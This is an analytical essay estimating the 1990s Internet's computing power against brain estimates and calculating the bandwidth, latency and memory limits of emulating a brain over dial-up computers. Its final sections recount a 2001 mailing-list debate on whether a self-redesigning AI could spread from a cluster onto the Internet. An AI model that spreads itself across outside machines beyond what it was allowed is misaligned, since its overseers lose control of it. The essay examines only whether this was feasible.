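In 1998, Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on its computers. The best machines AI researchers used in 1960 ran at about 1 MIPS, and so did a typical AI workstation in 1990. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether the field would therefore advance faster if it fired most of its researchers and gave the rest supercomputers. He also noted that Moravec's examples of progress were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought processor speed limited progress in them. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason faster chips would help with those.

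Moravec answered that AI researchers had never been able to afford real supercomputers, and that cheaper substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot's mapping program onto a CM-2, a machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. He had also run learning programs on a few dozen networked machines for weeks over the holidays, but he could not routinely use them to control a robot because their owners complained that it slowed their computers.

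He then worked through Hanson's proposal with a simple model in which the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, hardware good enough for human-level AI arrives in year 20. If the field fires all but ten and spends the savings on supercomputers, it arrives in year 14. But Moravec didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model needed to include how many trials AI would take and how their number depended on people and machines. He argued that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

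When pressed on how far he would take his view, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody dumped "100 Teraops on a few researchers overnight". That figure is his estimate of the brain's computing power, so even the best-known advocate of the view that hardware determines how fast AI advances did not think that much power would be enough by itself. He also said that human intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

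Others in the discussion disagreed about how much work remained. Clemmensen guessed that reprogrammable chips costing less than $6,000 could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power on problems other than chess. If so, he thought, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, was more sceptical. He recalled that the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme of the 1980s, had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, and little had come of it.

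Language models needed advances in both software and hardware. Researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind these models, until 2017, and no AI laboratory of the 1990s could have afforded the computing power to train GPT-3.

### A language model on a 1990s computer

In December 2024, EXO Labs tested language models on an old PC. The company's *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how its engineers bought a Pentium II machine with 128 megabytes of memory for £118.88. The processor ran at 350 megahertz, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. The engineers adapted a 700-line program for running language models and compiled it on the PC with a 26-year-old compiler. The last column of the table applies the rule of two operations per parameter to their results.

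| Model | Parameters | Word-pieces per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| stories260K | 260,000 | 39.31 | 2.0 × 10^7 |
| stories15M | 15 million | 1.03 | 3.1 × 10^7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimated) | 1.9 × 10^7 |

The largest model never ran in full, because it didn't fit in memory. EXO Labs estimated its speed by running a part that did fit and measuring how fast the PC could read from its disk. TechSpot reported this estimate as if the whole model had run. At the estimated speed, an answer of 100 word-pieces would take about three hours.

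The smaller models can write simple stories, so a 1998 PC could have done the same if the program and trained parameters had been available. Writing simple stories falls far short of a functional match. At the fastest rate in the table, a model with 49 billion active parameters would take nearly an hour to produce each word-piece. Producing 50 a second would take about 160,000 such PCs, even if none ever had to wait for another. Better code might reduce this number, because a 350-megahertz processor that completed one operation per tick would be more than ten times as fast. The programs for today's most capable systems did not exist in the 1990s, and a single PC would have been too slow and had too little memory to run them.

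Future programs might need much less computing. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that playing chess better than any person takes a "brain" much smaller than an insect's, and that nobody knows how much better suited human brains are to science than to chess. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky went further. He said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes could find no written justification for either claim, and he thought it was a plausible objection to the second that a 286 is too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of live video. Yudkowsky expected people to need a hundred or perhaps a thousand years to get close to AGI on the 1995 computer. If he is right, the hardware of the 1990s may have been sufficient in principle, but nobody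 at the time could have written the program.

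## How much computing power the networks of the 1990s held

Researchers can only estimate the Internet's computing power in the 1990s, by multiplying numbers of machines by their speeds. They can count every computer in the world, which gives an upper limit, or only those that were on the Internet.

### An inventory of the world's devices

The upper limit comes from Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who tracked 60 kinds of technology from 1986 to 2007, including newspapers, hard disks and mobile phones (*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, 2012). For computing, they multiplied the number of devices of each kind by the speed of one device and added up the results. They used a separate speed for each year's models because people keep old machines for years.

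They used about 300 sources for computing alone. They interpolated missing years and looked for a reasonable middle figure when sources contradicted each other. They present the results as approximations that others could improve.

By their count, all the world's devices together could carry out 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986, 2.25 × 10^16 in 1993 and 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000. The 2000 figure exceeds even the 10^18 that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for emulating a brain with simple spiking neurons. But most of that capacity was in chips that could not have run a brain model.

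Hilbert and López divide devices into general-purpose computers, whose users decide what the machines do, and application-specific chips, which each do one kind of job inside some other device. The first group includes personal computers, servers, mainframes, supercomputers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. In the second group, microcontrollers run microwave ovens and parts of cars, signal processors work in CD players and modems, and graphics chips draw the picture on a screen. Microcontrollers had most of the world's computing capacity until the mid-1990s, when graphics chips overtook them. The inventory covers only a sample of application-specific chips, so the true totals are higher.

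Nobody could have loaded a brain model onto the chip in a microwave oven. Graphics chips now run many AI systems and brain simulations, but in the 1990s they mostly followed fixed procedures for drawing images, and programmers could not use them for calculations of their own choosing.

The general-purpose subtotals come from Hilbert and López's paper in *Science*. Leitl (2011), in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*, copied the paper's text to a mailing list for people who build computer clusters. The table lists the subtotals and the totals for all devices, in instructions per second.

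| Year | All devices | General-purpose computers | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 41% |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 20% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 16% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 3% |

Using the total for all devices would therefore overstate the computing power of the world's computers by a factor of about five in 1993 and six in 2000.

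Even the smaller totals include pocket calculators, which made up 41% of general-purpose capacity in 1986, or about 1.2 × 10^14 instructions per second. That is slightly more than Moravec's estimate for a human brain, so by the loosest standard the world's pocket calculators together had enough computing power to emulate one.

Outside evidence gives some support to the inventory's growth rate. The Los Angeles Times' *Calculating the Revolution* cites the 1993 edition of the Computer Industry Almanac, a statistical yearbook, for an elevenfold rise in the total power of the world's computers over six years, probably ending around 1993. That is about 49% a year, close to the inventory's growth of about 47% a year in general-purpose capacity between 1986 and 1993. The agreement doesn't support the totals, since both sources could be too high or too low by the same factor.

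The Science paper gives no total for 1997. General-purpose capacity grew 66-fold between 1993 and 2000, or about 82% a year. At a steady rate, the total for 1997 would have been about 4.8 × 10^16 instructions per second. The real figure was probably a little different, because growth sped up during the decade and peaked in 1998.

### What a MIPS rating leaves out

Hilbert and López needed a common unit to add up the computing power of machines as different as mainframes and game consoles. In the second part of their article, they explain that they chose MIPS as measured by Dhrystone 1.1, a short test program from the 1980s, because MIPS was by far the most common measure in records from the 1980s and 1990s. Supercomputers and graphics chips usually have ratings in FLOP/s, which they converted into MIPS. Some engineers preferred a set of tests called SPEC, but its designers kept updating it,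 so scores from different years are not comparable.

Hilbert and López acknowledge that a MIPS rating depends on the design of the processor and on how fast the computer moves data in and out. The Dhrystone test can therefore favour some kinds of machine over others. It also does no arithmetic on fractional numbers, while most estimates for the brain are in FLOP/s, which measures that kind of arithmetic.

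A computer may run a program like a brain model much more slowly than its rated speed. The old PC on which EXO Labs ran language models, for example, performed less than one operation for every ten clock ticks. The totals in the inventory are therefore more likely to overstate the computing power of 1990s computers than to understate it.

The inventory also doesn't account for better software. Hilbert and López point out that people in 2007 could do things with 1 MIPS that nobody could have done with it in 1986, because programmers had found faster methods. This doesn't affect a comparison of raw capacity, but it is another reason why raw capacity is weak evidence of a functional match.

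### The fastest single computer

The fastest computer of the late 1990s was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Parallel.ru's *Top500* (1998) ranks it first on the June 1998 list, with a measured speed of 1.338 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a theoretical peak of 1.83 × 10^12. Bostrom's figure for the fastest computer in December 1997, about 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, falls between the two.

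The measured speed comes from Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a large set of equations. Our World in Data (2026) cautions that Linpack tests only one type of computation, so other programs often run at quite different speeds. But even at its theoretical peak, ASCI Red had less than 2% of the computing power that Moravec estimated for the brain, and his estimate is the lowest of those commonly cited.

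Supercomputers also made up less than 0.5% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity throughout the period from 1986 to 2007, according to the Science paper. Anyone looking for a brain's worth of computing power in the 1990s had to look at large numbers of ordinary machines.

### Counting the machines on the Internet

A host is a computer with its own address on the Internet. An American company called Network Wizards regularly counted the addresses with registered names. It found roughly 1.3 million hosts in January 1993, 16 million in January 1997 and 72 million in January 2000.

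The speed of a typical host is less certain. Moravec's desktop workstation ran at about 20 MIPS in 1992, which seems a fair figure for 1993, when many hosts were workstations and servers at universities and companies. For 1997, 100 MIPS is a plausible average. ASCI Red's 9,152 processors averaged 146 million FLOP/s each on Linpack, and a typical host was probably older and slower than one of these. For 2000, Moravec gave two speeds for a personal computer. He equated the brain with a million of them, which implies 100 MIPS each, but elsewhere he put them at 1,000 MIPS. A figure of 300 MIPS is about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

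1993: 1.3 million hosts × 20 MIPS = 2.6 × 10^13 instructions per second

1997: 16 million hosts × 100 MIPS = 1.6 × 10^15 instructions per second

2000: 72 million hosts × 300 MIPS = 2.2 × 10^16 instructions per second

The inventory provides an independent check on these estimates. The hosts account for 0.6% of the world's general-purpose capacity in 1993, 3% in 1997 and 7% in 2000. A share above 100% would have suggested an error. The Internet's capacity grew about 800-fold in seven years, compared with 66-fold for the world as a whole, because hosts became both faster and far more numerous. The Internet's estimated computing power in 1997 was about 1,200 times that of ASCI Red.

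Each sum could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Many companies kept their office computers behind a single gateway, so the survey missed them. Some registered names had no working machine behind them, and a large computer that served hundreds of people counted as one host, the same as a desktop. But the Internet was growing so fast that a threefold error shifts the date it reached a given capacity by only about a year.

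### Machines that were offline, switched off or busy

In the 1990s most home users connected to the Internet by telephone, and their computers were online only during the call. Internet providers typically kept a pool of addresses for their phone lines and assigned one to each customer who dialled in. The survey therefore counted something closer to the number of lines than the number of customers, so the host sums already leave out most home computers that were offline.

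The inventory's figures include computers that were offline. Hilbert and López report that people used the Internet for an average of 1.6 hours a day in 2007, or about 7% of the time. Dial-up customers of the 1990s probably spent no longer online, since a call tied up the phone line and many of them paid by the minute. Personal computers accounted for 86% of general-purpose capacity in 2000, or 2.5 × 10^17 instructions per second. If all of them had been on dial-up for 1.6 hours a day, the computers online at an average moment would have had a capacity of about 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per second. This is close to the host sum for 2000, but the match is partly luck, because many PCs had no connection and others were online all day.

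Office computers had permanent connections, but many people turned them off at night. There are no good figures for how many did. On the pessimistic assumption that every host was available only 7% of the time, the Internet's capacity would fall to about 1.1 × 10^14 in 1997 and 1.4 × 10^15 in 2000. The true reduction must have been smaller, because servers ran day and night.

The last correction is for the work the machines were already doing. Hilbert and López estimate that the hours people spent using general-purpose computers accounted for only 6% to 9% of installed capacity. The processors did less work than that, because a processor has little to do while somebody reads or types. Naik (2014), in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Kurzweil's estimate that home computers use only 0.1% to 1% of their capacity. Servers were busier, in use about a third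 of the time by Hilbert and López's estimate.

This correction is therefore small for a computer that was switched on and connected, and more than 90% of a typical PC's capacity was free. But if people switched their computers off whenever they stopped using them, only 6% to 9% of installed capacity was running at any given time. The capacity available for a brain model depended much more on whether owners left their machines on than on what they used them for.

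López and Hilbert (2012) state in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World’s Technological Capacity* that their computing figures are for the maximum installed capacity, so the inventory's total for 2007 already includes unused capacity. Naik instead describes that total as the number of computations people's machines actually performed, which would make the installed capacity more than ten times larger.

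### How many brains the Internet amounted to

The table divides each capacity by four of the estimates for the brain: Moravec's 10^14, Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15, Bostrom's 10^17, and the 10^18 for an emulation with simple spiking neurons. A result of 1 or more means the machines had at least one brain's worth of raw capacity. The results leave out the corrections for machines that were off or busy.

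| Machines | Instructions per second | Brains at 10^14 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 | Brains at 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet hosts, 1993 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 0.26 | 0.026 | 0.00026 | 0.000026 |
| Internet hosts, 1997 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| Internet hosts, 2000 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 220 | 22 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| All general-purpose computers, 1993 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 44 | 4.4 | 0.044 | 0.0044 |
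| All general-purpose computers, 1997 | 4.8 × 10^16 | 480 | 48 | 0.48 | 0.048 |
| All general-purpose computers, 2000 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 2,900 | 290 | 2.9 | 0.29 |

By Moravec's estimate, the Internet had less computing power than a human brain in January 1993, but passed that level around 1994 if it grew steadily. The 1997 figure would still be above that level if the host sum were three times too high. It would also be just above it under the harsh assumption that every host was available only 7% of the time, but not if both were true.

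If the brain's computing power is taken as 10^15, the Internet matched one brain around 1996, but its margin in 1997 was still too small to be sure of. By 2000 the margin was comfortable, since even the harsh test would leave the Internet with the computing power of 1.4 brains.

If emulating a brain takes 10^17 operations per second, the networked computers of the 1990s never had enough power. Reaching that figure in January 2000 would have taken about 330 million machines at 300 MIPS, more than four times as many as the survey counted. The combined power of all the world's computers, networked or not, did pass 10^17 before 2000, so counting every PC that ever went online, as if it were always switched on, might bring the total close. If emulation takes 10^18, even all the general-purpose computers on Earth were not enough.

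Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 falls between these cases. The Internet had less than a tenth of that in January 1997 and about 1.1 times that in January 2000. The claim on his website in March 2001 that the Internet had more computing power than a human brain "by some estimates" was therefore reasonable as a statement about raw capacity. Three or four years earlier, it would have been reasonable only with a lower figure for the brain. In a 1998 post, Yudkowsky assumed that a large part of the Internet had much less computing power than a brain. That fits Kurzweil's or Bostrom's figure but not Moravec's, by which the Internet already had the computing power of dozens of brains.

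Hilbert and López compared the world's computers with the brain's maximum number of nerve impulses. A note in the Science paper shows how they worked out that number:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 1,000 impulses per second = 10^17 impulses per second

By this measure, the world's general-purpose computers overtook one brain in about 1998 and equalled 64 brains in 2007. At the average rate of about one spike a second, the brain's figure would be 10^14, which these computers had already exceeded by 1986.

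### Using the right figure for the claim

The choice of brain estimate affects the result more than the choice of year. Raising the estimate from 10^14 to 10^18 divides the number of brains by 10,000, while the Internet's growth between 1993 and 2000 multiplied it by only about 800. The result for each version of the claim therefore depends heavily on which estimate belongs with it.

The claim is easiest to defend with Moravec's figure of 10^14, but that figure is for efficient substitute programs, most of which did not exist in the 1990s. By that figure, the Internet of 1997 had the computing power of 16 brains. Its hardware might have been enough for a functional match if somebody had already written the software, but the figure doesn't show that the network could have emulated even one brain.

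The higher estimates apply to emulation. If the required speed is 10^18, the Internet had about 1/600 of it in 1997 and 1/46 in 2000. Sandberg and Bostrom gave 10^22 for models with detailed ion currents. In 2000 the Internet had less than 1/400,000 of that speed, and all the world's general-purpose computers together had about 1/34,000.

The claim could still be true of emulation if an event-driven program with very simple neurons were faithful enough. Such a program might need only 10^15 operations per second, which the Internet of 1997 may have had.

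The other is to let the emulation run slowly. At 1/46 of the required speed, the Internet of 2000 would have taken 46 seconds to emulate one second of brain activity, if arithmetic had been the only limit. That is far faster than Izhikevich's 2005 simulation, which took 50 days for each second. But Izhikevich's 27 processors were in one cluster, while the Internet's hosts each had little memory and were connected mostly by slow links.

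## Whether a brain model could have been split across the 1990s Internet

Each computer in a brain emulation run over the Internet would have simulated a small part of the brain and sent any spikes leaving that part to other computers. The emulation's speed would have depended on how much each machine could store, how fast it could send data, and how long its messages took to arrive.

Suppose somebody had a complete wiring map of a brain with 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, and divided a model of it equally among 10 million home computers. Each computer would hold 10,000 neurons and 10 million synapses. Suppose also that the average neuron spikes once a second, and that each computer runs at 100 MIPS, a plausible speed for 1997.

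Arithmetic would have been the smallest problem. With Izhikevich's simple neuron model, 10,000 neurons take 130 million operations per simulated second, and 10 million arriving spikes add at least 10 million more. At one instruction per operation, the computer could do this in about 1.4 seconds. In November 1996, Eugene Leitl told the Extropians mailing list that a PC or workstation of the time could run only about 100 neurons in real time. At that rate, 10,000 neurons would run 100 times slower than real time. He didn't say which neuron model he meant, but his figure allows about a million instructions per second for each neuron, close to what the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes.

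### Storing the synapses

For each synapse, a computer has to store at least which neuron it leads to, how strong it is, and how long a signal takes to cross. Eight bytes are enough for this:

10 million synapses × 8 bytes = 80 megabytes

The old PC on which EXO Labs ran language models had 128 megabytes of memory, enough to hold the synapses, but many home computers of 1997 had only 16 or 32 megabytes. Eight bytes per synapse is also low. IBM's program had 16 bytes for each synapse, and 24 were used on the K computer, which would bring the total to 160 or 240 megabytes.

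A computer without enough memory could have kept its synapses on its hard disk. Disks were too slow for IBM's simulations, but they are less of a problem if the emulation runs thousands of times slower than a real brain. A disk that reads 5 megabytes a second takes 16 seconds to read an 80-megabyte file. If the program read the whole file once for every 10 milliseconds of brain activity, a simulated second would take about 27 minutes.

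Recomputing the synapses from a rule, as Izhikevich did, saves memory but can't reproduce a particular person's wiring. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of almost exactly this size, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Those nodes together have more than 10 petabytes of memory, yet the team still developed a way to regenerate synapses as needed to deliver each spike. They based the network on brain scans, which show the large-scale layout of the brain's connections but not individual synapses.

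Memory is the best argument for using the Internet. No single machine of the 1990s came close to holding the model, which would need a total of 800 terabytes across the 10 million computers. Even in 2007, IBM's Blue Gene/L had only 8 terabytes.

### Sending spikes through a modem

Home computers sent data through slow telephone modems. Sending 100 kilobytes took about 25 seconds, a rate of about 4 kilobytes a second, according to *Bandwidth and Latency*, a TidBITS article by the network engineer Stuart Cheshire.

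In the worst case, the 1,000 synapses of each neuron lead to neurons on 1,000 different computers. If each message takes 8 bytes, enough to identify the neuron and the time of its spike, each computer has to send:

10,000 neurons × 1 spike per second × 1,000 messages × 8 bytes = 80 megabytes per simulated second

Transferring 80 megabytes at 4 kilobytes a second would have taken 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. At 5 kilobytes a second, it would have taken 16,000 seconds. Office computers often had faster connections, but they had to share them. A 1.5-megabit line shared by 50 busy computers gave each one about as much capacity as a modem.

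*Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) puts neighbouring neurons on the same machine, which would remove many of these messages. If 99% of each neuron's connections were to neurons on the same computer, each spike would need only ten messages. Each computer would then send 800 kilobytes per simulated second, which would take 200 seconds at 4 kilobytes a second or 160 seconds at 5.

Keeping 99% of the connections on one machine is optimistic. If a 1.5-litre brain were divided equally among 10 million computers, each would simulate a cube of tissue about half a millimetre across, and many neurons in the cortex have fibres that spread several millimetres. But a spike needs only one message for each computer it reaches, however many synapses it has there. If each spike reached 100 computers, it would require 100 messages, and simulating one second of brain activity would take 2,000 seconds.

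The network between the modems could also have been a bottleneck. Ten million modems sending at full speed would have put 40 gigabytes a second onto the Internet, and providers didn't build their networks for every customer to send data all day. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) identifies uneven traffic between neurons as a main cause of congestion even inside supercomputers. On the Internet, the emulation would also have had to share the lines with other users' traffic.

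### Waiting for spikes to arrive

A faster connection doesn't remove latency, the time a message takes to get from one machine to another. Cheshire (1996) pointed out in *It's the Latency, Stupid* that combining slow links increases capacity but doesn't reduce latency, however many links are added. In the brain example, a second phone line would let a computer send twice as many spikes, but none of them would arrive sooner.

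A typical modem added about 100 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 for an office Ethernet connection. Low End Mac's *How Modem Latency Impacts Throughput* (1998) gives 110 to 159 milliseconds for a standard modem, whatever its rated speed. Most of this delay came from the design of the equipment, not the telephone line. In Cheshire's example, sending 100 bytes took 130 milliseconds: 52 to pass through the serial ports at the two ends, 50 while the modem waited for any more data, and 28 for the transmission.

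A spike sent from one home computer to another had to pass through two modems, so it took at least 200 milliseconds. Crossing the United States added about 40 more. Better modems could have removed much of the delay, but even light in a glass fibre takes 24 milliseconds to travel from Stanford to MIT.

If the program had to wait 200 milliseconds for data from other computers after each simulated millisecond, a simulated second would take at least 200 seconds, regardless of processor speed or network bandwidth.

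A program can reduce the waiting by storing spikes and exchanging them only as often as the brain's signal delays require, as was done on the K computer. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) describes simulators that use the shortest delay in the simulated network as the interval between exchanges. If that delay were 10 milliseconds, each simulated second would need 100 exchanges instead of 1,000, and the waiting would fall from 200 seconds to 20.

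The shortest delay between neurons on different computers might be much less than 10 milliseconds. On the K computer it was 1.5 milliseconds, which would mean about 133 seconds of waiting on the Internet. Sandberg's *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the brain's delays as a few milliseconds to 100. If a program exchanges spikes at a fixed interval, a short delay between even one pair of neighbouring neurons on different computers forces every computer to exchange spikes at that pace.

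Feng and colleagues found a way around this. In their model the average delay was about 76 time steps, but the shortest was only one. Their program first sends the spikes that are due immediately. It then uses any spare capacity to send spikes with longer delays, which the receiving processor holds until they are due. A 1990s program could have done the same, but connections with short delays would still have limited its speed.

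### Packets, slow machines and dropped calls

The Internet carries data in packets, each with a header that includes its destination address. With the usual protocols, TCP and IP, the header takes at least 40 bytes. An 8-byte spike message sent on its own therefore takes at least 48 bytes, six times its own size.

Batching would remove little of this overhead if the connections were random. In 10 milliseconds, each computer would have 100,000 messages to send to 10 million possible destinations, so most packets would carry a single spike. Simulating one second would take 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours.

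Feng and colleagues reduce this kind of waste by sending spikes through intermediate processors, which combine messages going in the same direction. On the Internet, the 10 million computers could have formed a grid with about 3,200 in each row and column. A spike would go along its sender's row to the computer in the destination's column, then along that column to the destination. Each spike would be sent twice, but a packet could carry about 30 spikes. Simulating one second would then take roughly 50,000 seconds instead of 120,000.

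Batching helps much more if the connections are local. Suppose each spike goes to ten other computers, and all the spikes from one computer go to the same 100 computers. If the computers exchange spikes every millisecond, most packets carry only one or two spikes, and headers make up about three-quarters of the traffic. Simulating one second then takes about 1,000 seconds, including waiting time. If they exchange spikes every 10 milliseconds, each packet carries about ten, and the time falls to 320 seconds.

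These figures assume that every computer keeps up. *A Measurement Study of Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Systems*, by Saroiu, Gummadi and Gribble, measured home and office computers whose owners used the file-sharing programs Napster and Gnutella in May 2001. Bandwidth, latency and availability varied by three to five orders of magnitude from one computer to another. A programmer could give fewer neurons to a machine with a slow processor or modem, but its messages would still have to travel just as far. Brief interruptions would matter too. If each computer had only a one-in-a-million chance of stalling during an exchange, about ten of the 10 million would stall in each one. At first, only the computers that needed spikes from the stalled ones would have to wait, but a computer that was always late would eventually delay the whole brain model.

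Disconnections would have been a worse problem. If the average phone call lasted an hour, about 2,800 of the 10 million computers would disconnect every second. Each replacement would need the 80 megabytes of synapse data that the missing computer held. Downloading that through a modem would take about five and a half hours, so the replacement would probably disconnect before it finished.

The synapses would therefore have to be stored on the owners' disks already, with spare copies on other computers. If each computer were available 90% of the time and disconnected independently of the others, each part of the brain would need seven copies to leave only about one part missing at any moment. This would take 70 million computers, nearly every host on the Internet in January 2000. If people were online for only 1.6 hours a day, each part would need more than 200 copies, for a total of over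 2 billion computers. The copies would also have to be kept up to date as the synapses changed.

The emulation might cope with losing one computer, which would hold a ten-millionth of the brain, since people can lose that many neurons without noticing. But if a million computers were missing at any moment, with different ones dropping out and returning, the emulation would always lack a tenth of its brain and probably wouldn't behave like the original person. It could instead pause until the missing computers came back, but with dial-up users that could take most of a day.

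### The speed that was possible in principle

The table shows how long the example would take if the network had no congestion, the synapses fit in memory, and every computer stayed connected and kept pace.

| Arrangement | Time for one simulated second | Time for one simulated minute |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Each spike reaches 10 other computers, exchanges every 10 milliseconds | 320 seconds | 5.3 hours |
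| Each spike reaches 10 other computers, exchanges every millisecond | About 1,000 seconds | 17 hours |
| Each spike reaches 1,000 computers, headers not counted | 20,000 seconds | 14 days |
| Each spike reaches 1,000 computers, one packet per message | 120,000 seconds | 83 days |

None of these speeds makes the calculation impossible. Even the slowest is about 36 times as fast as Izhikevich's 2005 run, and the fastest exceeds the speed of the K computer's simulation of a much smaller network. Neuroscientists have learned from simulations of only a few seconds of activity, so a run 320 times slower than real time could have been useful for research.

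At that speed, a ten-minute conversation with the emulation would take more than two days, and a day of the emulated person's life would take most of a year. With connections scattered at random, a day of life would take at least 55 years. The emulation might not notice, since its simulated surroundings could run slowly too, but it would be nearly useless to anyone outside.

In either case, more than 99% of the computers' capacity would be lost. With scattered connections and no headers, the 10 million computers would do as much arithmetic as about 700 of them working without interruption. With local connections, they would do as much as about 44,000. The supercomputer ASCI Red had far less raw capacity than the Internet of 1997, but at its measured speed it could have done the arithmetic for a simulated second in about 1,000 seconds, if it had had enough memory. That is three times as long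 as the best case for the Internet, and much less than the 20,000 seconds for scattered connections.

These calculations are for a very simple neuron model. More detailed neurons would need more arithmetic, but they wouldn't necessarily send more spikes. With the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the arithmetic would take about two minutes per simulated second, still less than communication would take in the best case. Splitting each neuron into hundreds of compartments would make arithmetic the main obstacle again.

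### Rogers's case against an Internet AI

Yudkowsky's claim that the Internet had enough computing power for minds beyond the human level led to an argument on the Extropians list in the last week of May 2001. Nobody worked through an example like this one, but James Rogers wrote that for most problems, spreading the work over slow links with high latency would *reduce* performance. He thought this was true of every plausible design for an AI.

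Rogers had made a related argument in April, in a discussion on another list with Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia. If a processor can do ten operations a second but receives enough data for only three, it does three. Tripling its speed hardly helps if it then receives only enough data for four operations a second. Rogers thought the brain avoided this problem by having billions of slow channels with low latency, whereas computers had a few fast channels with high latency.

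In the May debate, Rogers argued that adding machines to a distributed system speeds it up only to a point and then slows it down, because each new machine adds communication as well as computing power. With slow links, that point comes at a smaller number of machines. An AI able to understand this wouldn't spread over the Internet, because doing so would make it less capable.

Rogers also cited Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a calculation that can't be shared among machines limits the speed of the whole. For example, if 1% of a program has to run in sequence on one machine, even 10 million machines can't make it more than 100 times as fast. He expected any AI to have a "strong data inter-dependency", meaning its parts would constantly depend on one another's results. Copying the data to every machine wouldn't solve this, because the program would then have to keep the copies consistent.

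Rogers wrote that an Internet AI could in theory grow very slowly, but that a task that took a well-designed cluster in somebody's basement a day might take years over the Internet. That is a slowdown of at least several hundred times, which is within the range of the brain example. However, Rogers's comparison assumed an AI small enough to fit on a basement cluster, which couldn't have held the brain model.

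### Replies from Yudkowsky, Finney and Goertzel

Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't want to develop an AI on the Internet at first. He imagined it starting on a Beowulf cluster, a group of ordinary PCs joined by a fast local network, and moving to the Internet once it was good enough at programming to redesign itself. He reasoned that a mature AI could adapt to a distributed system fairly easily if a human programmer could in principle write code for one.

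Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI might send out many independent pieces of work and collect the results a second, a minute or an hour later. It could have a huge number of small, fast thoughts or a few large, very slow ones, but its largest fast thought would be no bigger than before. He conceded that a human brain was different: "Distributing a human brain over the Internet would slow it down."

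To compare the two cases he used a ratio, S, that he thought came from Anders Sandberg. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, defines it as:

S = length of the system ÷ (signal speed × time for one processing cycle)

The higher S is, the more cycles a processor goes through while waiting for information from elsewhere. For the brain, Sandberg used a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a cycle of a millisecond, so S is 1. He put the Internet at about 3, only slightly above the brain.

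The figure of 3 makes the Internet look far better suited to a brain than it was. It assumes a length of 1,000 kilometres, signals at the speed of light, and a cycle of one millisecond. Sandberg notes in the same passage that delays between continents were really hundreds of milliseconds. With a 200-millisecond delay and the same cycle, S is 200, which is also the slowdown for a program that has to exchange spikes every millisecond. If a cycle is one tick of a 100-megahertz processor, S is 20 million. Yudkowsky seems to have had something like this in mind, because he wrote that parts of the mind would be isolated for "millions, billions, or even trillions of ticks". He argued that this isolation didn't show how inefficient the AI's thinking would be.

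Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption software, agreed with Rogers that only a small fraction of problems suit a network like the Internet, and with Yudkowsky that nobody knew whether someone could design a mind that did. Finney's name is missing from the archived copy of his message, but Yudkowsky's reply identifies him. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan was circular, because the AI might need the Internet's computing power to become superhuman but have to be superhuman already to redesign itself for the Internet. He suggested that an "idiot savant super-coder" might manage the redesign, since the AI would need exceptional ability only in software design.

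Only Ben Goertzel, among the participants, described having designed software for this purpose. He and his colleagues had worked out Webworld, a framework for using the Internet to support their AI system, Webmind, but had built only a crude prototype. Goertzel thought that some parts of a digital mind suited the Internet very well and others did not. Holding a conversation or reacting to the senses in real time needed a supercomputer or a fast cluster. Remote computers with good, permanent connections could try out many candidate procedures and check with a central database to see how well each one worked. Computers on modems could do less, such as searching for better settings for the main system.

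Yudkowsky took up the same distinction in a later reply to Rogers, arguing that an AI would be a system of many parts, not one algorithm, so it could rewrite the parts that ran badly over the Internet and keep the rest on a central machine. Only thoughts that inherently needed a low S would have to stay together. Rogers answered that the central machine would then limit the whole system, and that any work connected loosely enough to send elsewhere would have almost no effect on the AI's core.

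### Fixed wiring and free design

Rogers's argument about data applies most clearly to emulation. An emulation's programmers can choose where to put each neuron and when to send its spikes, but they can't remove connections just because the network is slow. In *AIs on the Internut* (2001), Leitl added that the Internet also had the wrong shape. It consisted of trees branching from a backbone, while a mind would need a dense local mesh with a few long-distance links. Spikes between two neighbours' computers on different providers might have had to travel through a distant city.

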